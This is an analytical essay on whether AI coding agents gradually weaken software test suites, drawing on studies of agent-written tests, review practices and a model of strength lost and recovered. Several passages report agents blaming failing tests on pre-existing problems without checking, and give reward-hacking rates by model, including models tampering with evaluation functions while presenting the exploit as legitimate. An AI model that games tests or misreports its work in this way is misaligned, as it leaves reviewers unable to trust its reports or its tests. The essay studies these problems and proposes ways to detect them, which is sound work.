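An agent's own explanation is weaker evidence. In FeatureArc, agents ended 367 stages with one of their own tests failing. In 321 of those, the agent blamed something unrelated or an existing problem. It had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of the 321, although doing so would have confirmed an older problem. Many of these explanations may have been right, since 45% of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests. But someone who reads "pre-existing failure" in a commit message can't tell whether the agent checked.

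The hardware case is different because the edit can be justified and still weaken the test. In the earlier accuracy test, the target was 0.80 and the fault lowered the average to 0.77. Suppose a new graphics processor raises the standard deviation of the noise from 0.01 to 0.015.

| Hardware and tolerance | False alarms | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Old, 0.02 | 4.6% | 84% |
| New, 0.02 | 18% | 75% |
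| New, 0.045 | 0.27% | 16% |

After its tolerance is widened to three standard deviations, the test misses the fault five times out of six. The edit can still look justified, because the test used to fail on correct code in almost one run in five, and three standard deviations is an ordinary tolerance.

Someone should also check that the hardware is to blame by running last month's version of the program on the new processor. The explanation holds if the old version is just as noisy there. But if only the current version is noisy, the program may have a fault that the wider tolerance would hide.

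### Erosion without cheating

Agents do sometimes cheat. Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole to score well without really doing the task, and editing a test just to make it pass would be an example. In December 2026 the safety startup Gray Swan began publishing a tracker that includes the rate of reward hacking across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* give these figures:

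| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The choice of model evidently matters a lot. Even the low rates may matter, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, as Gray Swan points out, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Over 1,000 opportunities, a rate of 0.8% would mean about 8 cheats, and a rate of 4.1% about 41. These figures are rough guides at best for a real repository, since the scenarios test for reward hacking in general and an ordinary commit may offer no loophole.

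Test suites could still erode if the rate fell to zero, because neither the hardware edit nor a misunderstanding requires dishonesty. Wang and colleagues counted 239 stages in which an agent failed the hidden tests even though it had started from code that had passed so far, tested every acceptance criterion and finished with its own tests passing. The main cause was faulty logic or a misread specification in 54% of them, and a missed case or an incomplete implementation in another 24%. An agent that misreads a requirement is likely to write the same misreading into the test. The study doesn't report whether such tests would have entered a permanent suite, but in an ordinary repository nothing would stop an agent from committing them.

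Honest and dishonest edits are often hard to tell apart, and a plausible explanation doesn't guarantee that an edit is legitimate. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) reports that the models wrote out an explicit rationale in 72% of the reward-hacking episodes, which Thaman takes to mean that they often present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

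A wrong expected value in a test does the same damage whether the agent was cheating or made an honest mistake. The remedies differ, because better-behaved models would cheat less but could still make mistakes if they didn't know what the program is supposed to do.

### The argument from accumulation

The worry about gradual decline can be stated as an argument with three premises:

1. Some defensible edits reduce a suite's strength.
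2. Reviewers compare each change with the version just before it, so the reference point moves.
3. Strength comes back more slowly than it goes.

Therefore the suite gets weaker over time.

The hardware example supports the first premise, and so do real cases, such as the machine-learning projects that removed flaky tests or raised their thresholds. A critic could reply that an edit isn't defensible if a better repair was available, as it was in the hardware example. Averaging nine runs, with a tolerance of 0.015 on the average, would give the same 0.27% false-alarm rate as the wide tolerance and catch the fault 99.9% of the time.

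This is a fair objection, and it probably applies to many weakening edits. The time for extra runs may be fine for a single test that trains a small model in ten seconds, but for 50 tests that take ten minutes each, they would add almost 67 hours of computing to every full run. Some teams will reasonably accept a weaker test instead. The first premise only needs some cases like this, so I would treat it as established.

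### The moving reference point

The shop wants its pages to load in under 200 milliseconds, and a test enforces that limit. A new feature makes one page slightly slower, the test fails, and an agent raises the limit by 10%, to 220. The reviewer agrees because the feature is useful and hardly anyone will notice 20 milliseconds. After ten such increases, the limit is 519 milliseconds. The tenth reviewer sees it go from 472 to 519, which is also a 10% increase, so nobody has approved the full change from 200.

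Reviewers with little time are unlikely to look further back than the diff in front of them, and many now have less time per change. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people acting as reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed accordingly:

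| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code at these organisations had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% on other pull requests. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests by a human working with AI closed without explicit review.

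However, thinner review did not cause an obvious drop in quality at the company. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reviewers also still scrutinized AI-written changes, leaving about 9% more comments on them than on other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

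These results are evidence against the claim that more changes and less review quickly ruin a codebase. The researchers caution that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. The measures would also miss most weakened tests, because teams usually reverse a change after it causes visible trouble, and raising a limit from 472 to 519 causes none. A weaker suite could even lower the number of reversals, because it would expose fewer regressions soon after the merge.

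The best objection to the second premise is that a reviewer can look further back than the latest step. Git keeps every version, and a developer who has worked on the page for years may remember the original limit. An AI reviewer could compare a test with its version from a year ago in seconds. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, so many already have suitable tools. The premise therefore describes a common default, and a team that thinks to change it can do so fairly easily.

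### Does lost strength come back?

The third premise is the most doubtful. Kim and colleagues' findings on disabled tests support it, as does the lack of any prompt to tighten a loose assertion. Three benchmarks also provide evidence on how long other problems persist when agents keep building on their own work, but they measure production code, not test strength, so they support the premise only by analogy.

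In FeatureArc, Wang and colleagues gave agents each new specification in turn without telling them whether the previous stage had passed. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents passed the hidden tests for new behaviour in 70.2% of stages after a success and 22.6% after a failure.

But agents repaired the earlier error in 34 of the 50 stages where they noticed it. This suggests that finding old errors is a much bigger obstacle than fixing them.

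Pan and colleagues studied inherited changes more directly with SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. An agent attempted each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Across 1,996 pairs of attempts, agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own changes. The gap was 14 points when all earlier tests also had to pass.

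In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own version failed some earlier tests before the new task began. Only 1.9% of those attempts ended with every test passing.

The agents had never seen the tests, which makes that figure less damning than it looks. They received a new task and no sign that anything was wrong with the old work. An agent that inherits a weakened test also sees no sign of a problem, because the suite passes. The analogy is reasonably good on this point, and it suggests that agents will rarely restore lost strength unless something draws their attention to the loss.

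The same study provides the best objection to the third premise. When an agent's earlier work passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Agents then completed the new task with all tests passing 56.6% of the time when starting from their own code and 54.3% when starting from the developers' code, a difference that could be due to chance. So agents don't inevitably leave a project in worse shape for the next agent, and keeping the earlier tests passing seems to be enough to prevent it.

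It is enough, however, only if the tests are good. The benchmark's tests were hidden and fixed, so no agent could loosen them. In a real repository, a green result gives less assurance each time someone weakens a test. The finding therefore depends on the strength of the tests, which may be declining.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that agents often did worse when building on agent-written code, even though that code had passed the existing tests. They removed the bodies of some functions, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only versions that passed the tests of existing behaviour. Agents then attempted a further task on either the agent's version or the human original. The agents did worse on the agent's version in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. The clearest predictors of failure were subtle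 differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, which the tests presumably did not detect.

This partly contradicts SWE-Maintain. The models were older (two of the four were Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5) and the tasks were different, so either difference could explain the disagreement.

The third benchmark concerns the structure of the code. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measured what they call structural erosion, which is unrelated to the erosion of a test suite. It is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions:

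```
mass of a function  = number of independent paths × √(lines of code)
structural erosion  = mass of functions with more than 10 paths / mass of all functions
```

Suppose a program has four functions, each with 5 paths and 25 lines, and a fifth with 20 paths and 100 lines. The small functions have a mass of 25 each and the large one has a mass of 200, so structural erosion is 200 / 300 = 67%. That is close to the 68% average for the agents' programs. The average for 473 human-led repositories was 34%.

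Agents worked through 36 problems, extending their own code at each of several checkpoints. Structural erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the human repositories. It rose faster in the agents' code, by an average of 2.6 percentage points per checkpoint, against a median of 0.5 points between sampled commits in the human repositories. The true difference in speed is probably smaller, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small new program, while a commit may change only a few lines of a large one.

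Prompts that asked for cleaner code or a written plan substantially lowered the starting level but mostly didn't stop the rise. GPT 5.4 was an exception, with code that improved over time under one of the prompts. An instruction to write strong tests might similarly produce a better suite at the start but the same downward trend, although this experiment can't show that.

### How far would strength fall?

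Even if all three premises are true today, it doesn't follow that strength will keep falling. A simple model shows why. Let S be the share of some fixed set of faults that the suite catches, and suppose that each step (a week, say, or a pull request) costs 0.5% of the current strength and nothing ever comes back:

```
after 50 steps:   0.995^50  = 78% of the original strength
after 100 steps:  0.995^100 = 61%
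after 200 steps:  0.995^200 = 37%
```

No single step would look alarming, and nearly two thirds of the strength would be gone after 200 of them. But people and agents also add tests, tighten loose ones and write new ones after a bug gets through. Suppose that each step loses a share a of the strength that is present and recovers a share g of what is missing:

```
next S = S - a × S + g × (1 - S)
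```

Strength stops changing when the loss equals the gain:

```
a × S = g × (1 - S),   so   S = g / (a + g)
```

| Recovery g | Loss a | Level at which strength settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 80% |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 67% |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 80% |
| 0 | 0.005 | 0% |

With the values in the first row, a suite that starts at 95% will decline toward 80%, and one that starts at 50% will improve toward the same level. The third premise is true only of the stronger suite, which loses 0.475 points in the next step and regains 0.1, while the weaker one loses 0.25 points and regains 1. Decline is therefore not inevitable, and a weakening suite may only be settling at a lower level.

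The table also shows that faster work does not in itself weaken the suite. If agents double both the losses and the recoveries, the suite still settles at 80%, but sooner. If they double only the losses, it settles at 67%, and falls halfway from 80% to that level in about 23 steps.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times. If losses grew in proportion to pull requests and recoveries in proportion to reviewers, a suite at 80% would gradually fall to about 66%. Both assumptions are invented for illustration, and recoveries could grow much faster if agents did some of the repair work.

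The model leaves out dilution and the overlap between tests. More importantly, it assumes someone can find everything missing, and a wrong expected value that matches the code is very hard to find. Suppose nobody discovers a tenth of each loss, and keep a at 0.005 and g at 0.02. A suite that starts at 80% no longer stays there. After 1,000 steps it is at about 54% and still falling. At one step a week, that would take 19 years. If the same rates applied to each pull request, a repository that merged ten a day would reach that point in a little over three months.

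## What studies of agent-written tests have found

How far a test suite's strength falls depends on how fast it loses and regains strength, and those rates have to be measured in real projects. Most research so far has examined the easier question of whether agents' tests are good when they are new. There is less evidence on what agents do to existing tests. Two of the largest studies leave to future research the question of whether a single suite weakens over months of agents' work.

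### Undoing a fix

The most direct way to check a test that came with a bug fix is to bring the bug back. Leith did this for about a thousand Python tests.

1. Check out the project as it stood just after the commit that added the test, and confirm that the test passes.
2. Put the production files that the commit changed back to their previous contents, but keep the new test.
3. Run the test again. If it fails, it counts as effective.
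4. If it still passes, run it once more and record which lines it executes. This separates tests that ran the old code without detecting the difference from tests that never reached it.

Suppose a commit to the web shop corrects `>` to `>=` in a check against a 50-euro threshold and adds a test with a 50-euro basket. That test fails if `>` is restored. A test with a 60-euro basket would pass on both versions, so it would not catch the bug.

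Leith mainly studied Extractor, a 21,000-line tool that works out the message formats inside compiled Apple programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all its code and tests over several weeks, with one person giving instructions and no independent reviewer. In 78% of the episodes in which Claude wrote or edited tests, nobody had asked it to. Leith compared these tests with samples from Django and the data-analysis library Pandas, where people wrote most of the tests.

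| | Extractor | Django | Pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests scored | 298 | 350 | 350 |
| Failed with the old code, as they should | 288 (96.6%) | 342 (97.7%) | 334 (95.4%) |
| Ran the old code and passed | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Never reached the old code | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Extractor falls between the two human projects. With 95% confidence, its rate is at most 3.3 percentage points below Django's, but the samples are too small to establish whether there is a gap of a point or two. Mutation testing gave a similar result. Extractor's whole suite killed 399 of 679 mutants (58.8%), and the suite for Django's utilities, a component of about the same size, killed 396 of 679 (58.3%).

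In all three projects, the main cause of misses was a loose oracle, meaning that the test ran the changed code but its assertion also held for the old behaviour. For example, one Extractor test checks how the tool recognises a certain data structure from a text code. The commit had replaced a broad rule with a stricter one, but the test's input satisfies both, so the test passes under either rule.

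The protocol uses a bug that somebody shipped, which is a big advantage over artificial mutants. But it checks each test against only one fault, and it overrates tests of new functions. If a commit adds a function along with its test, undoing the commit removes the function, so the test crashes and counts as effective even if its assertions are weak.

AI agents had also reviewed the design of each test, so Leith could check how much this matters. The agents found weak assertions in seven Extractor tests, and manual analysis confirmed a defect in all seven. The protocol of undoing the commit had rated five of those seven as effective, three because they tested new functions. Half of the Extractor tests that the protocol did flag had no real defect.

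The reviewers also found defects that a quick reading would miss. One Extractor test was meant to check that a lookup prefers an exact match to a partial one. Its data had only one entry, so both kinds of match gave the same answer, and the test still passed with the exact-match step disabled.

### Other projects and older models

Extractor is Leith's own project, so Leith also looked for others. Most repositories advertised as written entirely by Claude were only a few hundred lines long and had no real test suite. The two large projects that qualified were Quay, a registry for software containers, and AWX, a web interface for the automation tool Ansible. Both mix human and AI code. A Quay maintainer told Leith that Claude had produced the pull requests largely on its own, with explicit instructions to write tests. The AWX developers didn't reply, so nobody outside the project knows how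 much people revised its tests.

The table shows the share of mutants that individual tests killed in the code they ran, and the share of tests with a critical defect. A defect was critical if a live check proved that the test did not check what it was supposed to or missed a fault it should have caught.

| Tests | Mutants killed | Tests with a critical defect |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor (Claude) | 46.3% | 6 of 298 (2.0%) |
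| Quay (Claude 4.6 models) | 44.8% | 8 of 214 (3.7%) |
| AWX (Claude Opus 4.6 and later) | 58.8% | 3 of 102 (2.9%) |
| Django (mostly people) | 50.0% | 5 of 342 (1.5%) |
| Pandas (mostly people) | 45.7% | 1 of 344 (0.3%) |

Leith concludes that tests by recent Claude models are no weaker than the human ones. The kill rates support this better than the critical defects do. Across the five projects, 17 of the 614 Claude tests had a critical defect (2.8%), compared with 6 of the 686 human tests (0.9%), a larger gap than chance would usually produce. But the projects differ in much besides who wrote the tests, and Leith warns that one or two borderline judgements could change their order. The safer conclusion is probably that serious defects are rare in all five.

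The model's age made a bigger difference. Among Quay tests written by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models, 24 of 233 (10.3%) had a critical defect, compared with 3.7% of tests by later models in the same project. Leith left the older tests out of the main comparison for this reason. The study covers only Python, which may be Claude's best language, and only one family of models.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) covers more models but much shorter tasks. The researchers examined patches by 18 models, including several from late 2026, for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from Python projects. Agents edited a test file in 81.5% of the patches. To find out whether the added tests were useful, the researchers planted 1,962 mutants in the patched code of 271 tasks and ran three sets of tests against them.

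| Tests | Mutants caught |
|---|---|
| Tests that the agent added | 68.1% |
| Existing regression tests in the same files | 45.6% |
| The benchmark's own tests for the task | 77.1% |

The first two rows are not a fair comparison of agents and people, because the existing tests predate the change and so weren't written with the new code in mind. The benchmark's tests are a fairer comparison because they include tests that developers wrote for the same change. The benchmark's tests did better than the agents' tests, but they had the advantage of also including older tests.

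The agents' new or strengthened tests caught 102 mutants that the benchmark's tests missed, about 5% of the total, so a project that merged such patches would often gain some test strength along with the new code. The main limitation is that Goel and colleagues analysed only patches that solved the task, which leaves out most cases where an agent misread a requirement and built the same mistake into its tests. Agents also wrote most of their tests after the fix, and few runs include a test that first failed and then passed.

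### Counting assertions

Two other studies analyzed the text of tests without running them. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 patches to test files, from 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. They classified each patch by the assertions in its added lines. A comparison with an expected value, or a check for a particular error, type or member of a list, counted as a strong signal. A null check, a bare true-or-false check, a mock assertion, a snapshot or no assertion counted as weak or absent. By this measure, 80.2% of the patches had weak signals or none.

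That sounds terrible, but a patch contains only what changed. Suppose an agent renames the courier's `rate` method to `quote` and updates the test to match:

```diff
 def test_small_order_pays_rate_plus_ten_percent(small_basket):
     courier = Mock()
-    courier.rate.return_value = 6.00
+    courier.quote.return_value = 6.00
     assert delivery_fee(small_basket, courier) == 6.60
```

The test still requires a fee of exactly 6.60. But the patch doesn't add the line containing the assertion, so it would go into the no-assertion category.

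Banik and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report new files separately, because the patch for a new file contains the whole file. The share of new files with a strong signal ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. These figures are much more informative than the 80.2%, and Codex's is low enough to be worrying. Some files without a strong signal may be harmless, since the search covered any source file in a test directory, including shared helper files that don't need assertions.

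The agents in the study were active between December 2024 and July 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. Codex opened 65% of the pull requests. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people's patches would have scored better.

*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared 179,732 Python test files from agents' pull requests with 24,941 from people's, using the same underlying dataset as Banik and colleagues. Among the assertions that the study's program recognised, 85.4% of those in the agents' files were strong, compared with 88.1% of those in the people's files, a small difference.

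The program looked for assertions written as method calls, such as `self.assertEqual(...)`, the style of Python's built-in test framework. It missed plain `assert` statements, which pytest tests normally use, as do all the Python tests for the web shop. As a result, it found assertions in only 1,730 of the human files (7%) and 29,353 of the agents' (16%). Jhanglani and colleagues themselves say that this invalidates a direct comparison.

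The paper's other results are also interesting but weakly supported. Agents' test files included more kinds of awkward input, such as zero, an empty list or a missing value, with an average of 0.62 kinds per file against 0.32 in the other group. But these averages are not adjusted for file length, and longer files have more room for such inputs. The paper also reports that neither group tested a negative number. That is almost certainly an artefact, because Python's parser represents -1 as a minus sign applied to 1, so a search for the constant -1 finds nothing.

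Agents' files also had more features that can make a test flaky, such as random numbers or reading from disk (0.41 per file against 0.30). The design included running 1,000 of the flagged tests from each group 100 times to see which were actually flaky, but the paper gives no results for that step.

### Why the figures differ

The studies seem to contradict each other mostly because their percentages count different things. The apparent contradiction is greatest between Banik's and Jhanglani's studies, which used the same dataset.

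| What the figure counts | Agents | People | When the agents worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test patches with a strong signal in the added lines | 19.8% | Not measured | December 2024 to July 2025 |
| Recognised Python assertions that are strong | 85.4% | 88.1% | To mid-2025 |
| New Java tests with any explicit oracle | 93.6% | 89.4% | January 2025 to April 2026 |
| Python tests that fail when someone undoes the commit | 96.6% | 95.4% to 97.7% | 2026 |

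The first row is a share of patches and the second is a share of assertions, so files with no assertions would lower the first figure but not affect the second. Jhanglani and colleagues found no recognisable assertion in 84% of the agents' files, which is close to Banik's 80.2%, though the reasons for the two figures partly differ.

The third row comes from Milanese and colleagues, who counted individual test methods, which excludes helper files without tests. They counted even a null check as an oracle. Unlike Banik and colleagues, they included only merged pull requests, so reviewers had a chance to reject or repair the worst tests.

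The Quay tests suggest that the models also improved over the period. Old figures for weak tests may therefore be a poor guide to the tests that agents write now, though those weak tests may still be in the repositories that merged them. There is little evidence that recent agents write poor new tests, and decent evidence that the best ones write tests about as good as those in well-run human projects. This is reassuring about dilution, but we can infer very little from it about erosion of the tests a project already has.

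### Changes to existing tests

Milanese and colleagues have the best evidence on what happens to old tests. They collected 114,134 pull requests merged into 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. Of these, 18,375 had traces of agent work. They used the other 95,759 as the human group, although some may be unmarked agent work.

The important feature of the design is that it compares agents with people inside the same repository, for pull requests of the same size. Simple totals can mislead, as an invented example shows:

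| Share of pull requests that change tests | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 85% | 80% |
| Project B | 40% | 30% |

Agents change tests more often than people in both projects. But if people divide their work evenly between the two and agents do two thirds of theirs in project B, the overall rate is 55% for both groups. Similarly, in the real data, the two groups changed test code almost equally often across all repositories, but agents changed it noticeably more often within a typical repository.

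The study expresses its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In a typical repository, 56.4% of agents' pull requests with 50 changed lines included test changes, compared with 43.8% of people's:

```
agents:      56.4 / 43.6 = 1.29
people:      43.8 / 56.2 = 0.78
odds ratio:  1.29 / 0.78 = 1.65
```

A ratio above 1 means that agents do something more often. The ranges below cover pull requests where the tests were linked to production changes, those where the tests accompanied unrelated production changes, and those that changed only tests.

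| The pull request | Odds ratio | Difference per 100 pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a test | 1.50 to 1.58 | Agents do so in 7 to 10 more |
| Modifies a test | 0.70 to 0.76 | Agents do so in 5 to 8 fewer |
| Deletes a test | 0.51 to 0.77 | Agents do so in 1 to 4 fewer |

An agent that rarely touches existing tests has fewer chances to weaken them, but it also lets more of them go stale. Agents did worst on stale tests in the TEBench benchmark. Milanese and colleagues suggest that obsolete tests may accumulate where agents contribute most, and that teams may need to explicitly ask agents to maintain tests. The gap between agents and people is usually wider in repositories where people often adapt or remove old tests.

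When agents modified a test, they were somewhat more likely than people to add an assertion (23.5% of modified tests against 19.6%, odds ratio 1.31). The study detected no difference in how often agents and people removed assertions (14.0% against 13.9%, odds ratio 1.01).

These counts can't distinguish a stronger assertion from a weaker one. A rewritten assertion counts as one removal and one addition, whether it changes from `== 6.60` to `> 0` or the reverse. The results are evidence against agents routinely deleting assertions, but they provide almost no evidence about whether agents loosen them.

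### An odds ratio of 0.008

The study did measure one unmistakable kind of change, when a modified test lost all its checks in a pull request. In total, this happened more often to tests that agents modified (458 of 57,858, or 0.79%) than to tests that people modified (1,658 of 336,752, or 0.49%).

The statistical model produced the opposite result, with an odds ratio of 0.008. This would mean that in a typical repository, agents are far less likely than people to remove the checks from a test. Milanese and colleagues rightly decline to interpret it.

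A few pull requests removed the last remaining check from many tests at once, but most did not do this to any test. The model would normally account for this by treating tests from the same pull request as related. The researchers could not estimate that part of the model and had to leave it out, so a pull request that removed the last check from 50 tests counted much like 50 separate pieces of evidence.

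Repositories also differed enormously. On the logarithmic scale that the model uses, the average difference between agents and people was -4.83, but its standard deviation across repositories was 6.29. Converting back gives the following odds ratios:

```
average repository:            e^(-4.83)        = 0.008
one standard deviation above:  e^(-4.83 + 6.29) = 4.3
```

The statistical model implies that agents do far better than people in the average repository but worse in about 22% of repositories. The estimates clearly showed agents losing oracles more often than people in seven repositories, and less often in none. The very low average describes repositories where hardly any test loses its oracle, whoever edits it.

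Some of the losses may also be harmless. If someone moves a test's assertions into a shared helper method, the test counts as having lost its oracle even though it checks as much as before. The researchers did not inspect individual cases. They conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether agents weaken modified tests more often than people do.

Maintainers also can't rely on an average here, because a team whose repository resembles one of those seven has a problem even if the typical repository looks fine. A team can easily check whether its modified tests still contain an assertion.

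### Why a failing test gets edited

Counts of edits don't show whether the old test was wrong. Session transcripts can help, because they record failures that the agent fixed before committing. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, examined the transcripts of Extractor's development and found 105 occasions when Claude generated code and the record was complete enough to analyse. On 15 of them, a test run exposed a mistake that Claude then corrected.

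| What was wrong | Occasions |
|---|---|
| The new test or its test data | 8 |
| The production code | 4 |
| An existing test that Claude had not updated after a correct change | 3 |

In 11 of the 15 cases, the production code was right and the tests needed correcting. This suggests that a rule against editing failing tests would block more good repairs than bad ones, at least in a project like this. An AI model assigned the causes, and a person checked each defect and corrected two mistakes. But the study did not evaluate whether the repaired tests were strict enough, and fifteen cases from one project are far too few to estimate a general rate.

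In the transcripts, Claude sometimes broke the code on purpose, confirmed that a test failed, and then restored the code, which is mutation testing by hand. This is encouraging because an agent that does it after editing a test would notice at once if the test had stopped checking anything. Leith could discover this habit only from the transcripts, because Claude never committed the deliberate faults.

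### One suite over time

None of these studies compares a test suite with an earlier version of itself. Leith scored each test at the commit that introduced it, Goel and colleagues looked at single patches, and Milanese and colleagues compared individual pull requests. Milanese and colleagues write that only a longitudinal analysis of each project's history can establish whether maintenance shifts to people and obsolete tests accumulate. Jhanglani and colleagues also call for long-term research on how often teams remove, rewrite or disable agent-written tests.

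In the Java repositories, agents added about 122,000 tests with an explicit oracle, while 458 modified tests lost theirs, a ratio of roughly 270 to 1. For people, the ratio was about 140 to 1. Suites in both groups would be getting stronger very quickly if every test were worth the same and could weaken only by losing its last check.

Neither condition holds. Most new tests probably check new behaviour, so they don't replace a lost check on old behaviour. The count of losses also leaves out loosened assertions, wrong expected values, deleted tests and stale tests, which are likely to be far more common than tests with no check left. Both ratios are totals across all repositories, so they have the same weakness as any other pooled figure. At most, they show that the complete loss of assertions is a small part of how a suite changes.

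The projects are also too young to reveal much about slow decline. The median repository in the Java study was 1.3 years old, and 40% of the agents' pull requests dated from its last two months. Extractor took only several weeks to build, and most of its code never changed after Claude first wrote it, so its tests had little time to become outdated. Such a project can show that an agent can build a decent test suite, but not how useful the suite will be after two years of changes by agents that know nothing about the original work.

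Bailey and Cadar (2025), as summarised by Milanese and colleagues, followed nine mature projects over a decade and found that overall coverage rose while many individual changes remained poorly tested. A similar study of repositories that agents maintain is missing and would be useful, but it wouldn't settle whether their test suites weaken, because coverage can keep rising while assertions get looser. Settling that would require running old and new versions of the same suite against the same faults.

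## Warning signs that can be counted in the commit history

Running old and new versions of a test suite against the same faults takes a lot of computing. A project can start with counts that take less, because Git stores every edit to a test and the CI server logs which tests ran. A script can calculate these counts for last year as well as for today. They can show where to look, but not how many faults a suite would miss.

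The logs are the data most likely to be missing. *T-Evos* (Chen, Chen and Wang) points out that developers often keep them only for a certain period, and that recreating them means rerunning the tests for every commit. It is much easier to save, after each run, a small file listing every test's name, result and number of attempts.

### Tests that don't run or don't count

A test runner first collects the tests, which means finding them, and then executes them. The simplest measure is the percentage that it executes:

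```
execution share = tests that ran to a pass or a fail / tests collected
```

A fall in the share of collected tests that are executed usually means that someone has skipped tests. The reason may be harmless, such as a batch of new Windows tests that can't run on a Linux server. The share doesn't reflect tests that someone excludes through configuration, because they disappear from both the collected and executed counts. If a project collects 100 tests and skips 5, the share is 95%. If someone then excludes those 5, the runner collects and executes 95, and the share rises to 100%.

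Comparing the names of the executed tests with an older list shows which tests no longer run. Each missing name needs an explanation, and there is often a good one. A 2012 study of six Java programs, which Milanese and colleagues summarise, found that developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed. Such comparisons take little effort. *Silent Success* (2026) describes nine cases in which people concluded more than their evidence supported, including one where a release check passed on the basis of checks that never ran. In seven of the nine, a single query, command or comparison would have exposed the mistake.

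The age of a skip is the number of days since someone added the current skip mark. Many old skips suggest that people have forgotten them, although a test that can never run on a given system will also have an old skip. Average age is a poor summary because it falls when someone skips another test. If one test has been skipped for 300 days, skipping a second today cuts the average from 300 to 150. The sum of the ages, in test-days, avoids this problem, but it falls when someone deletes a skipped test, even though deletion makes the loss permanent.

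Retries per passing run is the number of retries in passing CI runs divided by the number of passing runs. If 200 passing runs needed 30 retries, the figure is 0.15. A rise means that more tests are failing intermittently in runs that eventually pass. The cause could be a real fault or an overloaded server. The figure also falls when someone widens a tolerance until a test stops failing, so a fall isn't necessarily an improvement.

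A project that doesn't retry failed tests can still detect flaky tests by running its suite several times on the same revision. Bailey and Cadar (2025), in *Code, Test, and Coverage Evolution in Mature Software Systems*, ran the suites of nine C and C++ projects five times at each of up to 2,500 revisions. The share of revisions with results that differed between runs ranged from 0.5% for the library APR to 59.8% for the database Redis. This share had risen in all six projects for which they had figures from a decade earlier.

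### What the tests accept

The exact share is the percentage of assertions that compare a result with one specific expected value. It falls when someone replaces `== 6.60` with `> 0`. It also falls when someone sensibly stops comparing the full text of error messages, or adds many range checks.

New tests can hide a fall in the share of assertions that are exact. If 80 of 100 assertions are exact and someone loosens 10 of them, the share falls to 70%. If new features then add 50 exact assertions, the share returns to 80% (120 of 150). Calculating the share only for tests that exist in both versions avoids this problem. Even then, the share doesn't reveal wrong expected values, because an assertion that checks for a wrong value still counts as exact.

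Tolerances need a record with one line for each, containing the test's name, the expected value, the first recorded tolerance, the current one and the cumulative change:

```
cumulative change = current tolerance / first recorded tolerance
```

Dividing a test's current tolerance by its first tolerance gives a factor, so 4 means that the test now accepts a difference four times as large. If the test used to require an exact match, its first tolerance was zero, and the record should give the difference between the two tolerances instead. A change of units can produce a large factor without making the test less strict. For example, if prices are now stored in cents instead of dollars, a tolerance of 0.01 becomes 1 and the factor is 100. The record includes the expected value because someone can also let a result drift by changing that value and leaving the tolerance alone. It doesn't show when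 a test starts comparing less of the output.

### Results that someone has rewritten

Snapshot updates per production change is the number of existing snapshots that commits rewrite, divided by the number of commits that change production code. A project with 60 updates in 200 production commits has a rate of 0.3. A high rate suggests that people are approving more stored output than they can read, though a website redesign would also raise the rate for a few weeks. The rate doesn't measure whether the new output is correct, and a wrong fee in one snapshot barely changes it. Someone should separately list updates in commits with no production change and check whether a library upgrade explains them.

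The last count is the number of tests per 100 commits that failed in the last run before a commit, had their expected value edited in that commit, and passed afterwards. Many of these edits will be correct, but some may have replaced the required value with the program's actual output.

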